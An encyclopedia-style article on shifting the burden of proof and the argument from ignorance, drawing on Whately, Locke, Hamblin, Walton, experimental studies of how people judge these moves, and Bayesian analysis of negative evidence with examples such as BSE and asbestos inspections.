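# The onus probandi fallacy and the argument from ignorance

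## The burden of proof and the fallacy of shifting it

A person commits the onus probandi fallacy, or shifts the burden of proof, when they make a claim and, when asked for reasons, demand that the doubter prove the opposite. *Onus probandi* is Latin for "burden of proof". Logic textbooks class this as an informal fallacy, meaning a fault in how people conduct an argument rather than in its logical form. They often conflate it with the argument from ignorance, which concludes that a claim is true because nobody has shown it false, or false because nobody has shown it true.

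In a stock example, A remarks that newspaper journalists are becoming less objective, B asks why, and A replies that B should explain how they are just as objective as they used to be. Frans van Eemeren, Bart Garssen and Bert Meuffels (2009), in *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness*, find several mistakes in this reply. A treats B's question as a claim that journalists are as objective as ever, but doubting a claim is not the same as holding its opposite. This turns a dispute over one claim into a dispute over two, and A then stops defending the original claim. If B declines to defend the view A has assigned, the discussion stops. If B accepts, they argue about that view instead, and even if B argues for it badly, A's claim has no more support than it had at the start.

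Outside textbooks, people usually shift the burden of proof less bluntly. In 1981 a former Dutch interior minister, Mr Geertsma, told a magazine he suspected that money from bank robberies was paying for the actions of squatters and anti-nuclear protesters. He added that he could not prove it and that it was not his responsibility to find out. This left the investigating to anyone who objected to the allegation, though he never explicitly challenged them to disprove it. Similarly, the Dutch television licence service wrote to people missing from its records, pointed out that almost every home had a set, and enclosed a form on which those without one had to say so.

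### Burden, standard and presumption

The burden of proof is the obligation to support a claim, to a certain standard, when someone challenges it. The idea comes from the courts. Under Roman procedure, the accuser had to argue the charge first, the defence then argued its counter-case, and the accuser could reply. The jurist Paulus stated the principle in the *Digest* (XXII, 3, 2) as *ei incumbit probatio qui dicit, non qui negat* ("proof falls on the one who asserts, not on the one who denies").

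Van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst applied the principle to ordinary discussion. They founded pragma-dialectics, a theory that treats argument as an attempt by two parties to resolve a difference of opinion. One of its rules is that whoever advances a standpoint must defend it if asked. Because the obligation begins only with that challenge, people don't have to give reasons for every passing remark. The parties can also agree on a different arrangement, as when a doubter takes over the defence to test it.

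The standard of proof is how strong the support for a claim has to be. Douglas Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, lists three standards that courts recognise: a preponderance of the evidence, clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond reasonable doubt. A prosecutor whose evidence makes guilt merely likely loses a criminal case, though the same evidence might win a civil one. Walton includes the standard in his definition of the burden of proof, which is the weight of argument one side needs to persuade the other reasonably. People in everyday disputes rarely agree beforehand on how much support is needed, and some who argue about who has to prove a claim probably disagree about how much proof would be enough.

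Later writers on presumption mostly start from the account that the English logician and archbishop Richard Whately gave in *Elements of Rhetoric* (1836 edition). For Whately, a presumption is a proposition that "must stand good till some sufficient reason is adduced against it", and he warns against confusing this with probability. A man in possession of a property keeps it until a rival establishes a better claim, whether or not most possessors are the rightful owners. Presumptions can also partly take the place of proof. In Walton's example, a court may presume that a person is dead if they vanished more than seven years ago and nobody has heard from them since. The presumption holds until somebody produces evidence that the person is alive.

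### Shifting, evading, and who has something to defend

A speaker can also break the rule by evading the burden of proof, which means refusing to defend one's own claim without shifting the burden to anyone else. The most common way to do this is to call the claim self-evident ("there can be no two ways about it"). Van Eemeren and colleagues describe two others. A speaker may vouch for the claim personally, so that doubting the claim means doubting the speaker, as the football coach Leo Beenhakker did when he guaranteed that Ajax's supply of young players would run out within two years. Or the speaker may word the claim so that no counterexample can refute it. If someone asserts that Germans are "essentially" war-minded, a critic who points to peaceable Germans can always be told that they are not typical of the essence. A speaker who shifts the burden accepts that someone must give reasons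 but picks the wrong person, whereas one who evades it denies that reasons are needed. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Labrie (2021) treat both as breaches of a single burden-of-proof rule.

The fault a speaker commits depends partly on the kind of dispute. In a one-sided dispute ("non-mixed" in the literature), one party makes a claim and the other only doubts it, so only the first has a burden of proof. In a two-sided dispute ("mixed"), the parties make opposite claims and each must defend their own. Strictly, shifting can happen only in a one-sided dispute, because it means inventing a second claim that nobody has made. In a two-sided dispute the second claim already exists, so a party who answers "no, you prove it" and never returns to defending their own claim is evading their burden, not shifting it.

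The distinction bears on a favourite classroom example in Lander University's online logic text *Argumentum ad Ignorantiam*. Johnson says it is impractical to send astronauts to Mars because the money should go to people in need. Hanson replies that it is not at all impractical. When Johnson asks why he thinks so, Hanson challenges Johnson to prove him wrong. The text presents this as an attempt to shift the burden. But Johnson has made the opposite claim and given a reason for it, rather than merely doubting Hanson's. By the stricter classification, Hanson is evading a burden he took on when he contradicted Johnson. The label matters less than the fact that Hanson's claim has no support, and refuting Johnson's argument would not provide any. Even if the money would be well spent on Mars, the journey might still be impractical because of radiation.

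### "You can't prove a negative"

Hanson's claim has a "not" in it, but negative claims can be proved. A glance into the refrigerator proves that there is no milk in it, and Euclid proved that there is no largest prime number. People in Hanson's position often plead that one can't prove a negative, which would leave the affirmative side of every dispute with the whole burden. The negatives that are hard to prove are those about everything, everywhere. *Burden Of Proof* (1998), a conference paper on French television debates about the paranormal, includes the argument that believers should carry the burden because it is almost impossible to establish that something does not exist, while its existence could in principle be shown. That is a sensible point about how much one would have to search, but it has little to do with negation. The affirmative sentence "every swan is white" demands the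 same search as "no swan is any colour but white", because they make the same claim.

"Denying" a claim can mean withholding assent from it or asserting that it is false, and only withholding assent carries no burden of proof. Paulus's maxim excuses the one who denies, so it can look like support for the slogan if the reader doesn't distinguish these meanings.

The Dutch Association against Quackery announced that a gel from VSM, a maker of homeopathic medicines, was "ineffective and/or useless". In the lawsuit that followed, the Supreme Court told the association to refrain from such publications. The verdict irritated the biochemist Piet Borst, who imagined selling "Borst water", tea diluted a billion times with tap water, as a remedy for chronic fatigue. On his reading, he could advertise it without any evidence, while the association could not call it useless. Van Eemeren and colleagues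 think he is right, and take his point to be that both parties had a burden of proof. The company claimed that the gel worked and the association claimed that it did not, so each had to defend its own claim. The association could hope to meet its burden, for instance with trials in which the gel did no better than a placebo. If it had said only that it had seen no good evidence for the gel, it would have had much less to prove.

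Courts sometimes require proof of a negative. Under the doctrine of contributory negligence, an injured person cannot recover damages if their own carelessness contributed to the injury. Walton reports that in some American states the plaintiff had to prove that they had not been careless, while in England and other states the defendant had to prove that the plaintiff had been. The law put the burden on opposite sides of the same question, which would make no sense if negatives could not be proved.

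### When "you prove it" is a fair reply

Whately compares a person who has the presumption on their side to troops in a fortress, who may be strong enough to hold the walls against any attack but still lose if they march out to fight in the open field. In his example, the right response to an unsupported accusation is to deny it and defy the accuser to prove it. Someone who instead collects every circumstance that points to innocence will often fall well short of certainty and may even raise new suspicion, in effect helping the audience forget that the accuser has offered no evidence.

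Walton finds the same error in a parliamentary exchange. A questioner asks why constituents are the targets of "savage and unacceptable" cutbacks, and the answer is that the government is doing its best to retrain employees and to proceed humanely. The answer may be true, but it doesn't challenge the contentious claim in the question, for which the questioner owed some support. Wim Kok, then leader of the Dutch Labour Party, avoided this error. When an interviewer asked him to substantiate his denial that his party's ministers lacked creativity, he said that the burden lay with whoever was throwing the mud.

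Strictly speaking, "I did not do it" is also a claim. Van Eemeren and colleagues excuse the accused from having to defend it first, on grounds of fairness. They borrow a principle from civil procedure that the claim that is easier to defend should be defended first. A person whose partner alleges an affair can hardly prove that there wasn't one, while the accuser presumably has some ground for the charge. Once the accuser presents that ground, the accused has to answer it.

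Challenges to a settled view are more contentious. Whately sees a presumption in favour of every existing institution, because change is not a good in itself, and against every "paradox", by which he means an opinion contrary to the prevailing one. Reformers and dissenters therefore bear the burden of proof. He allows that one presumption can cancel another. He considers a restriction an evil in itself, so a person who wants to abolish one may fairly ask its defenders to show that it is necessary. He also thinks that holding the presumption has a disadvantage, since people who have always had it may never have looked for reasons and so have none to give when they meet the first good objection.

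Suppose two people disagree about raising a speed limit from 120 to 150 kilometres an hour. On Whately's account, the defender of 120 need only reply to the case for change. Van Eemeren and colleagues reject this as conservative and as a breach of their rule. Both people have made claims, so both must give reasons, even if the presumption may settle who speaks first. Whately's own definition seems to favour his critics here. If a presumption is not a measure of probability, it can guide a parliament to leave the limit alone in the meantime, but it gives nobody a reason to believe that 120 is the better limit, so someone who asserts that it is better claims more than the presumption supports.

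It may also be unclear which view is the settled one. The disputants in *Burden Of Proof* argue at length about this. A rationalist professor says he has nothing to prove because the burden falls on the one who makes the claim. The medium facing him replies that the reverse is true, because mediums are not scientists and lack the means to explain what they do. The same paper quotes two physicists, Targ and Puthoff, who held in 1977 that the burden lay with sceptics who wanted to exclude the possibility of paranormal abilities. Unlike a trial, a television debate has no judge to settle such questions, so each party can propose the rule that suits it.

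Someone who has already defended a claim does not have to defend it again to the same opponent if nothing has changed, and can fairly ask what was wrong with the first defence. (Nor does anyone have to keep arguing with a challenger who will not commit to anything or follow any rules.) The French parapsychologist Yves Lignon replied to a critic in this way on television in 1988, saying that he had published experiments and that the critic should say where and how they went wrong. Whether that was fair depends on facts outside the exchange. If the critic had the experiments in hand, Lignon had given his reasons and it was the critic's turn to respond, but if Lignon was only alluding to them, he was assuming what was in dispute.

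### How ordinary arguers judge the move

So far, the rule rests on an argument about what helps people resolve disagreements. Van Eemeren and colleagues tested experimentally whether people without training in argument accept the rule. They gave 39 students 48 short dialogues and asked them to rate how reasonable the last contribution was, from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). In twelve of the dialogues, a speaker shifted the burden of proof, much as in the exchange about journalists. Another twelve contained a direct personal attack, twelve contained the retort that the opponent is no better, and twelve contained no fallacy.

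The students rated shifting the burden 2.37 on average, against 4.51 for the sound moves. They thought it was about as bad as a direct insult (2.75), with no statistically reliable difference between the two, and clearly worse than the "you too" retort (3.78). The sound moves scored only a little above the midpoint of 4, so the gap between the averages for shifting the burden and the sound moves is more informative than either average alone.

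Answering a question with a demand is also rude, so the experimenters asked 20 of the students to explain some of their scores in writing. About three quarters could explain roughly what was wrong. One wrote, "A switches it around". Only one answer referred to bad manners.

That level of insight is probably due in part to the wording. The speaker who shifted the burden nearly always said "you prove it" or something similar, which may have called the proverb to mind. When the speaker evaded the burden by calling the claim obvious, students still rated the move lower than sound moves (3.04 against 4.68), but in a follow-up with 47 students, barely a third could state the rule. When the speaker said "trust me" or "I guarantee it", none stated the rule, although most could say what was wrong in the particular case. People who would immediately notice a blunt shift might well miss one as indirect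 as Geertsma's.

A further experiment tested the fair uses of the reply. The conference paper *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* (2002) reports it, and the 2009 book gives fuller figures. Seventy Dutch pupils aged 17 and 18 rated 32 dialogues on the same seven-point scale. In half the dialogues, the parties held opposite views and the last speaker put the whole burden of proof on the other side. The experimenters varied what that speaker was defending.

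| Last speaker's move | Mean score |
|---|---|
| "You prove it", with no presumption on the speaker's side | 2.72 |
| "You prove it", in defence of a commonly accepted belief | 3.45 |
| "You prove it", in defence of the existing state of affairs | 3.48 |
| "You prove it", in reply to an accusation | 5.28 |
| Sound moves | 5.68 |

The pupils accepted the reply from an accused person, rating it statistically no differently from a sound move. They judged evasion less harshly when the evader had a presumption on his side, but still rated it below the midpoint. Their judgments are closer to van Eemeren's view than to Whately's, though they show some sympathy for Whately's defender of the fort. Whether the speaker stated the excuse ("you are the one who wants change") or left it unsaid made no difference.

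The leniency towards presumptions is the less secure of these findings. An earlier experiment with 50 respondents had found no reliable evidence of it. Evasion scored 2.61 when a presumption was involved and 2.59 when none was. Van Eemeren and colleagues suspected that their own design was at fault. The four-turn dialogues may have been too long for respondents to keep in mind, and the speaker who evaded the burden was attacking the accepted belief, whereas in real disputes the defender more often tries to evade it.

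## The argument from ignorance from Locke to Hamblin

John Locke gave the argument from ignorance its Latin name, *argumentum ad ignorantiam*, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), but he didn't mean what the term means now. At the end of a chapter on reason, he listed several ways people get an opponent to agree, or at least to stop objecting. One is to require the opponent to "admit what they allege as a proof, or to assign a better". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fallacies* explains that the ignorance Locke had in mind is comparative. The opponent may know something about the matter but doesn't have a better argument.

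Suppose someone says that a neighbour must be rich because he drives a new car. A friend replies that a new car doesn't show that. The first speaker asks for a better argument about the neighbour's finances and, when the friend admits to having none, declares that the friend must accept the original one. ICAR's *Ignorance*, an encyclopedia entry from a French research laboratory, describes the tactic in similar steps and finds nothing wrong with most of them. It is fair to ask people why they doubt an argument, but the last step is a mistake, because a person can see that an argument is bad without having a good one to replace it. Locke objected that another man is not proved right "because I know not a better".

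Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, concludes that Locke was describing an unfair shift of the burden of proof, not an inference from missing evidence. That is close, but Locke's disputant first tries to meet the burden by offering a proof, and then asks too much of the doubter. Lander University links Locke's definition to Hanson, who said "try to prove me wrong" about the mission to Mars, but, unlike Locke's disputant, Hanson had offered nothing to support his claim.

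Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought Locke had been too severe. In a reply published in 1765, he accepted the argument where there is a presumption, since people may then reasonably keep their opinion "till the contrary is proven". The concept of presumption came from Roman law, and *Presumptions and Cognitive Simplicity in Leibniz and Early Modern Legal Theory* (Blank, 2020) describes presumptions as traditional tools for reasoning under uncertainty. Leibniz's exception covers many ordinary decisions. If someone at a meeting proposes a plan, invites objections and hears none, the group can reasonably adopt it without claiming that it is the best one possible. But the presumption needs a basis other than the opponent's silence. We have no grounds to presume that people with new cars are rich, so the friend's lack of a better argument doesn't settle the question.

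### The textbook fallacy

Modern textbook authors used Locke's term for a different argument. Irving Copi's *Introduction to Logic*, an influential mid-twentieth-century textbook, included it among eighteen informal fallacies. In a later edition, Copi and Carl Cohen defined it as calling a claim true merely because "it has not been proved false". Unlike Locke's argument, this one can be made without an opponent and without anyone having offered a proof.

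The argument from ignorance can be used on either side of a question, as in Copi's stock example about ghosts. One person argues that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't, and another argues that they don't exist because nobody has proved that they do. If both premises are true and this way of arguing is sound, ghosts both exist and do not exist. *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002) makes the same point about God. A believer who argues this way cannot reject the form of the atheist's argument without also rejecting their own.

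The arguer confuses two kinds of negation. He or she starts from "not-P has not been proved", takes this to mean "not-P is false", and concludes that P is true, since either P or not-P must be. The last step is valid, but the one before it is not, because an unproved claim can be true.

The best-known real case is Senator Joseph McCarthy's. In 1950 he told the Senate that he had little information about one man on his list of suspects, except that nothing in the files disproved the man's Communist connections. Few people's files would prove that they had no such connections, so he could have said the same of almost anyone.

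Hinton distinguishes another use of the term "argument from ignorance", for provisional reasoning from missing evidence. Such reasoning is sometimes sound, and defending it does not mean defending McCarthy's reasoning or the tactic Locke described.

### Hamblin's attack and his dialogue system

In *Fallacies*, the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin (1970) called such textbook chapters the "standard treatment", which he described as "debased, worn-out and dogmatic". He thought that textbook writers repeated a tradition without understanding its history, and that what they wrote had almost no connection with the rest of modern logic. He may have exaggerated how similar the textbooks were. He said that nearly all of them defined a fallacy as an argument that seems valid but is not, although later research found that this definition was less common than he suggested.

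The argument from ignorance illustrates Hamblin's complaint about history. The textbooks called it invalid and traced it to Locke, but Hamblin read Locke as offering a "classification of assent-producing devices" without clearly condemning any of them. This reading perhaps slightly understates Locke's criticism, since he did deny that the devices prove anything. But Locke never called them fallacies, and the argument he described was not the one in the textbooks.

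Hamblin's remedy was to study how people argue with each other as well as the logical form of their arguments. Formal logic can't explain what is wrong with begging the question, for example, because an argument that assumes its own conclusion is valid. According to course notes on the book from McMaster University, he proposed to extend logic with "formal dialectic", the study of dialogues that follow exact rules. A fallacy could then be a breach of those rules.

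Chapter 8 of *Fallacies* contains several such systems. In the one Hamblin called the "Why-Because system with questions", two players, White and Black, take turns, and a public record lists each player's commitments. Players who assert a statement add it to their own commitments, whether or not they believe it. A player can say "No commitment A" to withdraw an earlier assertion of A, or to make clear that they never accepted it. Players can also ask "Why A?" to request an argument for A.

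Walton (2011), in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*, states the rule for answering this question in a simplified form. The player must do one of three things:

- assert A;
- say "No commitment A"; or
- offer some statement B together with "if B, then A".

In the earlier example about journalists, A answered B's "why?" by telling B to defend the opposite view. That reply is against the rules in Hamblin's game, because "Why not-A?" is not on the list of permitted answers. If A opened with the same demand, B could answer "No commitment", since B had made no claim. Hamblin considered forbidding players to ask "Why A?" of someone who was not committed to A, but he did not insist on it, and the "No commitment" answer makes such a ban less necessary.

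In other ways the rule is lenient. Walton notes that it differs from the usual duty to defend a claim, because a player may just assert A again. Elsewhere in the paper, he says Hamblin's players must prove a challenged assertion or give it up, which is hard to reconcile with letting them repeat it.

Hamblin replaced the burden of proof with what he called "initiative", which Walton explains as something like having the upper hand as the argument moves back and forth. Walton says that Hamblin did not deal specifically with the burden of proof in his work on dialogue systems and fallacies, and supposes that he found it too complex for one chapter. Walton himself distinguishes a global burden, which the parties settle at the start and which determines who has won at the end, from a local burden, which arises whenever someone challenges a particular assertion. He thinks initiative corresponds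 to the local burden. Hamblin therefore has no account of what each side must have proved by the end, or to what standard.

The value of adding a local burden is debatable. Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, whom Walton cites, accept that a discussion needs a global burden but doubt that it needs a rule for each claim. A speaker who leaves a claim unsupported risks failing to persuade, which they regard as a disadvantage to the speaker, not a burden of proof in the usual sense. Walton concedes that this is a fair question, since people who want to persuade already have a reason to support what they say.

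### The stolen rake

Walton tests an extended version of Hamblin's system on a seven-move argument about a garden rake. Alfred claims that Bob stole it from Kathy, and Dana claims that he did not. Dana first asks Alfred why he thinks so, and Alfred answers that Bob took the rake from Kathy's yard. When Dana asks for support for that, Alfred says that Mary saw Bob take it. At move 5, Dana objects that Mary has lied in the past. At move 6, rather than defend Mary, Alfred asks Dana to prove that Bob did not steal the rake. Dana replies that Bob has a bill of sale showing that he bought it.

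Walton calls move 6 an attempt to shift the burden of proof and says some people would call it an argument from ignorance, but neither description fits well. The dispute is two-sided, so Alfred is not inventing a claim for Dana to defend. He also doesn't break Hamblin's rule about answers, because Dana made an assertion at move 5 and did not ask "Why?". Move 6 isn't an argument from ignorance because Alfred draws no conclusion from anything Dana has failed to prove.

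Alfred does leave an objection unanswered. He could have said that an old lie is a poor reason to doubt what Mary says now, or asked Dana to show that Mary had lied at all. If he never returns to the objection, he is evading his burden of proof, but the dialogue ends too soon to tell. At move 6 he takes the initiative and starts pressing Dana instead of defending, but he still has to show that there was a theft.

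The move also backfires. Walton thinks Dana wins with the bill of sale unless Alfred can discredit it, because nobody can steal their own property. He adds that it might be fair to hold Alfred to a higher standard of proof anyway, since Alfred is accusing someone of a crime.

The example also shows why Walton had to modify the system. To support the charge of theft by saying that Bob took the rake, Alfred would need to add "if Bob took it, he stole it". Hamblin's logic allows no exceptions to such a statement, yet Bob might have borrowed the rake with Kathy's permission. Walton therefore allows rules that hold in general but have exceptions. He also exempts common knowledge from the duty of defence, so a player who mentions that Los Angeles is in California does not have to prove it.

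If Dana had been unable to answer at move 7, Alfred would have been no closer to showing that Bob was a thief. If Alfred had then claimed that Bob must have stolen the rake, he would have committed the argument from ignorance.

### A wrong demand and a wrong conclusion

Someone shifts the burden of proof by making a wrong demand about who has to give reasons, before the argument has properly started. The argument from ignorance comes at the end, when someone wrongly draws a conclusion from a failure to give those reasons. People confuse the two partly because the demand so often leads to the conclusion.

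CAUL OER Collective's *The Burden of Proof and Arguments from Ignorance*, a chapter of an open textbook, gives an example in which a pesticide manufacturer both shifts the burden of proof and argues from ignorance. In a dispute over whether using NoMoreBugs on tomato plants is bad for your health, the manufacturer says that the product is safe, that the other person has no evidence that it isn't, and that the company will keep selling it. The manufacturer leaves the customer to find evidence against its claim, then treats the customer's lack of evidence as the reason to believe it. Someone who grows a few tomatoes is unlikely to have run toxicity tests, so requiring the customer to produce the evidence makes it likely that there won't be any.

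The legal scholar Richard Gaskins sums up the combination as "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". According to *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010), he considers this the unspoken structure of an increasingly common style of public argument.

Each fallacy can also occur alone. If B refuses to argue that journalists are as objective as ever and A drops the subject, A has shifted the burden of proof without concluding anything from B's refusal. Conversely, suppose a believer in ghosts rightly accepts the burden of proof, presents the best evidence available and fails to convince a sceptic. If the sceptic says this failure proves there are no ghosts, that is an argument from ignorance, even though nobody shifted the burden. Whether the sceptic may presume that there are none is a separate question. A person can also argue from ignorance when reasoning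 alone, with nobody to shift a burden to.

The two mistakes are nonetheless related. Hinton quotes Walton's earlier description of the argument from ignorance as a move from not being committed to a proposition to being committed to its opposite. In Hamblin's terms, the arguer treats "No commitment A" as an assertion of not-A. Someone who shifts the burden of proof makes a similar error about another person, by treating a doubter as an opponent with a claim to defend. This may be why people who commit one of these fallacies so easily commit the other.

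### From "not disproved" to "reasonable to believe"

In *Arguing from Ignorance*, the philosopher Jonathan Adler (1997) says he wants to keep the argument from ignorance separate from the burden of proof. He also thinks the textbook version is too crude to explain why anyone finds the argument convincing. People rarely go straight from "nobody has disproved it" to "it is true". On his account, they first infer that the claim is possible because nobody has disproved it. They then conclude that they shouldn't reject it and should keep an open mind, and finally that it is reasonable to believe it.

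Adler's opening example comes from the film *Twelve Angry Men*. The juror played by Henry Fonda, the only one to vote "not guilty", asks the others to suppose that they are wrong. Another juror retorts that one can suppose anything, even that the building will fall on his head. Adler sides with the second juror, who knows that the building is not about to collapse even though he can't prove that a collapse is impossible.

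That reply is aimed at the first stage. People who say that alien abductions are "consistent with the evidence" may mean only that the stories fit what we know under some set of assumptions. Any story does if one can add undiscovered laws of physics and a conspiracy to suppress the reports. The relevant question is whether our evidence and background knowledge already give us adequate reason to reject the stories, and Adler thinks they do. The stories are hard to reconcile with well-established physical laws, and there are credible psychological explanations of why people tell them.

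The next stage depends on an ambiguity in the word "possible". A claim is barely possible if we cannot strictly rule it out, and seriously possible if it deserves investigation. Adler argues that we slide from the first meaning to the second because we expect speakers to be helpful. If someone tells us that a claim has not been disproved, we assume that this sets the claim apart, even though the same is true of countless claims that nobody takes seriously. He borrows an example from Aristotle, in which someone cites Zeno's argument to deny that it is better to take a walk after dinner. This is not a medical argument, because it applies to everything and not to walks after dinner in particular. McCarthy's remark about the files worked in the same way, by sounding like information about one man.

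Even a serious possibility does not make belief reasonable. Adler is arguing mainly against William James, who claimed in "The Will to Believe" that when the evidence about God is indecisive and the choice matters deeply, a person may choose to believe. James thought that suspending judgment was in practice no different from disbelief. Adler replies that suspending judgment is still a different attitude, and the only one open to people who recognise that their evidence does not settle the question. He invites the reader to try to believe that the number of stars is even. Nobody can disprove this, yet we can't believe it while fully aware that we have no evidence for it.

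The jury is an awkward example for Adler because Fonda's juror can acquit without believing that the defendant is innocent. He only has to find that the prosecution has not proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so he never needs Adler's last stage. Adler can still answer that a bare supposition is not a reasonable doubt, because otherwise no jury could convict.

Adler's analysis explains McCarthy's success better than the textbook definition does, since a listener who would never have accepted "not disproved, therefore true" might well have accepted "not disproved, therefore suspicious". It fits the pesticide manufacturer less well, because the manufacturer declares the product safe without first arguing that this is possible. Adler is right that the argument from ignorance can succeed when nobody has misplaced a burden of proof, but a misplaced burden can still help it succeed. The first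 premise in his analysis is that nobody has disproved the claim, and an easy way to obtain that premise is to give the job of disproving the claim to someone who can't do it.

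## When a lack of proof is a good reason

A person sitting indoors hears no rain on the roof and concludes that it isn't raining. She has no proof that it is dry, only a lack of evidence that it is wet, yet few people would accuse her of a fallacy. Walton (1995), in *Arguments from Ignorance*, a book that later writers usually date to 1996, uses an example like this on its first page. He argues that the argument from ignorance is a genuine, very common and legitimate type of argument, although people sometimes misuse it. His scheme, slightly simplified, has two premises and a conclusion:

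- If A were true, we would know that A is true.
- We do not know that A is true.
- So A is not true.

The textbook fallacy has only the second premise. The first is called the closure premise because anyone who relies on it assumes that their knowledge of the subject is closed, meaning that it leaves out nothing relevant.

Adding the closure premise removes the contradiction about ghosts. The sceptic has to assume that we would know if there were ghosts, and the believer that we would know if there weren't. If both assumptions were true, we would already know whether ghosts exist, and one side's premise that we lack proof would be false. So at most one of the two arguments can have all true premises.

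Walton words the closure premise as A "would be known to be true", without specifying who would know it or when. Tuzet (2015), in *On the Absence of Evidence*, points out that this could mean people would know after a complete investigation, or would know here and now. The first meaning makes the premise easy to accept, but hardly anyone who uses the argument has completed such an investigation. The second is what people usually mean, and it often makes the premise false. Walton therefore claims only that the conclusion is plausible if the premises are. In Hinton's version of the premise, if A were true, we could reasonably expect reliable evidence of it to be available to us. This also answers the believer who "just knows" that there are ghosts, since only evidence that both sides can examine counts.

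### Testing the closure premise

The closure premise is safest when there is a complete list. Poland is not on the list of countries that have won the football World Cup, so Poland has never won it. Hinton thinks this isn't an argument from ignorance, because the person who has the list is not ignorant of anything relevant. If the list were missing the winner for one year, the same reasoning would be weak. It is weaker still when nobody knows how much is missing. Some of Aristotle's works are lost, so we can't conclude that he never discussed a subject just because the surviving works don't mention it. Some lists can never be complete. To show that a drug harms nobody, researchers would have to test it on everyone alive and everyone not yet born, so regulators settle for a minimum amount of testing.

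In another of Walton's examples, the FBI thoroughly investigates a man called Bob and finds no sign that he is a Soviet spy, so the commission in charge concludes that he isn't one. Walton accepts this conclusion as plausible but not certain, because new evidence could overturn it. He also wonders whether it is really an argument from ignorance, since the investigators have learned something about Bob. Tuzet, who distinguishes knowing that there are no footprints in the snow from not knowing whether there are any, would call their result negative evidence. Either way, the argument depends on the FBI having looked, and on whether Bob would have left evidence to find. Good spies take care to leave none, so the investigation is a better reason to think that Bob is not a careless spy than to think that he is not a spy at all.

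Silicone breast implants, one of the case studies in Walton's book, are harder to judge. Tuzet uses them to illustrate the textbook fallacy, which can lead people to conclude either that the implants are safe or that they are unsafe. By the early 1990s, thousands of women with implants had reported autoimmune diseases and other illnesses, and in 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned the implants for most cosmetic uses. According to the Manhattan Institute, a think tank critical of the implant lawsuits, the FDA's commissioner acknowledged that he was acting only because manufacturers had not conclusively shown the implants to be safe, as the law required. He was applying a burden of proof, not arguing that the implants were dangerous. But lawyers used the fear that followed to sign up tens of thousands of clients, so many people had probably taken "not shown to be safe" to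 mean "unsafe".

The FDA partly lifted the ban in 2006 as more evidence came in. By 2011, when the medical blog Respectful Insolence published *Breast implants and a rare cancer*, the question was whether implants might cause such a cancer. Studies large enough to detect a rise in common illnesses could easily miss a disease that affects very few women. The closure premise can therefore hold for one kind of harm and fail for another, even though calling implants "safe" implies that they cause neither.

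The wording of official statements can hide this problem. *The Use of "No Evidence" Statements in Public Health* (Cummings, 2015) quotes several about PIP, a brand of silicone implant. In January 2012, a British expert group found no evidence that PIP implants carried a higher risk of breast cancer than other silicone implants. A few months later, Ireland's chief medical officer said there was no evidence of increased cancer risk for women with PIP implants. The British group had only compared brands, so its finding could not on its own show whether silicone implants in general cause cancer.

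Cummings's clearest contrast is between BSE ("mad cow disease") and scrapie, a similar brain disease of sheep. After BSE appeared in British cattle in 1986, officials kept repeating that there was no evidence that it could infect people. This was true for years, but such diseases can take decades to produce symptoms, so no human cases would be expected at first even if BSE could infect people. In March 1996 the government announced that it had spread to humans. For scrapie, a team of researchers concluded in 1987 that people do not catch it, after a 15-year study of the corresponding human disease in France and a review of the world literature. Cummings considers this a good argument because the researchers had watched for long enough and had searched what was known. Later assessments of the risk from BSE relied on this conclusion, but the long record of scrapie could not establish whether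 BSE, a new disease, would infect people.

### The lost dress

A customer who has lost her receipt claims compensation from a dry cleaner for a lost dress. The cleaner produces his books, which contain no entry for the dress, and the judge rules for him. Walton thinks the judge was right. He adds that the customer could not have argued the reverse, that she must have left the dress because the cleaner's records did not prove she hadn't.

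The closure premise explains why the same missing entry supports the cleaner and not the customer. If she had left the dress, the cleaner would normally have recorded it, so the missing entry is some evidence that she didn't. Her argument would need the premise that there would be a record if she had not left the dress, but dry cleaners don't record clothes that people don't bring in.

Walton instead says that the customer lost because she had the burden of proof and did not meet it. Both explanations support ruling against her here, but only Walton's would if the cleaner kept careless records. The missing entry would then be poor evidence that there had been no dress, but the customer would still lose because she would have nothing to support her claim, and the judge would not need any view about where the dress was.

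### How much does a failed search tell us?

In June 2002, Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, said of weapons inspectors' failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq that "the absence of evidence is not the evidence of absence". In October 2004, after 1,200 inspectors had searched the country for 15 months, the British prime minister Tony Blair accepted that there had been no stockpiles ready for use. Hinton points out that Blair's conclusion needs the premise that such a large search would have found any that existed.

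Treating the closure premise as simply true or false makes such cases hard to compare. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, use probabilities instead, and conclude that the textbook examples are weak arguments rather than unsound ones. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, set out the calculation. It needs three numbers: how probable A was before the search (the prior, p), how often the search finds A when A is there (s), and how often it gives a false alarm when A is not there (f). If the search finds nothing, the probability of A is:

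(1 − s) × p / [(1 − s) × p + (1 − f) × (1 − p)]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 old houses contain asbestos, so p is 10%, and inspectors wrongly report asbestos in 5% of the houses without it. They will correctly find nothing in 855 of the 900 clean houses. Good inspectors, who detect asbestos 95% of the time, will also find nothing in five of the 100 houses that have it. Poor inspectors, who detect it only 20% of the time, will find nothing in 80 of them.

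| Chance of detecting asbestos that is there | Houses where inspectors find nothing | How many of these have asbestos | Probability of asbestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 860 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 20% | 935 | 80 | 8.6% |
| 5% | 950 | 95 | 10% |

All three inspectors could truthfully write "we found no evidence of asbestos". That finding almost rules out asbestos if it comes from the good inspection, but barely changes the probability if it comes from the poor one. An inspection that is equally likely to report asbestos whether or not it is present provides no evidence either way. The prior probability also matters. If half the houses had asbestos, a negative result from the good inspection would still leave a 5% chance of it.

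Hahn and colleagues argue that finding something is usually stronger evidence than finding nothing, but this case is an exception. When the good inspection reports asbestos, it is right in only 95 of 140 houses, or about 68%, because the many clean houses produce many false alarms. When it reports no asbestos, it is right more than 99% of the time.

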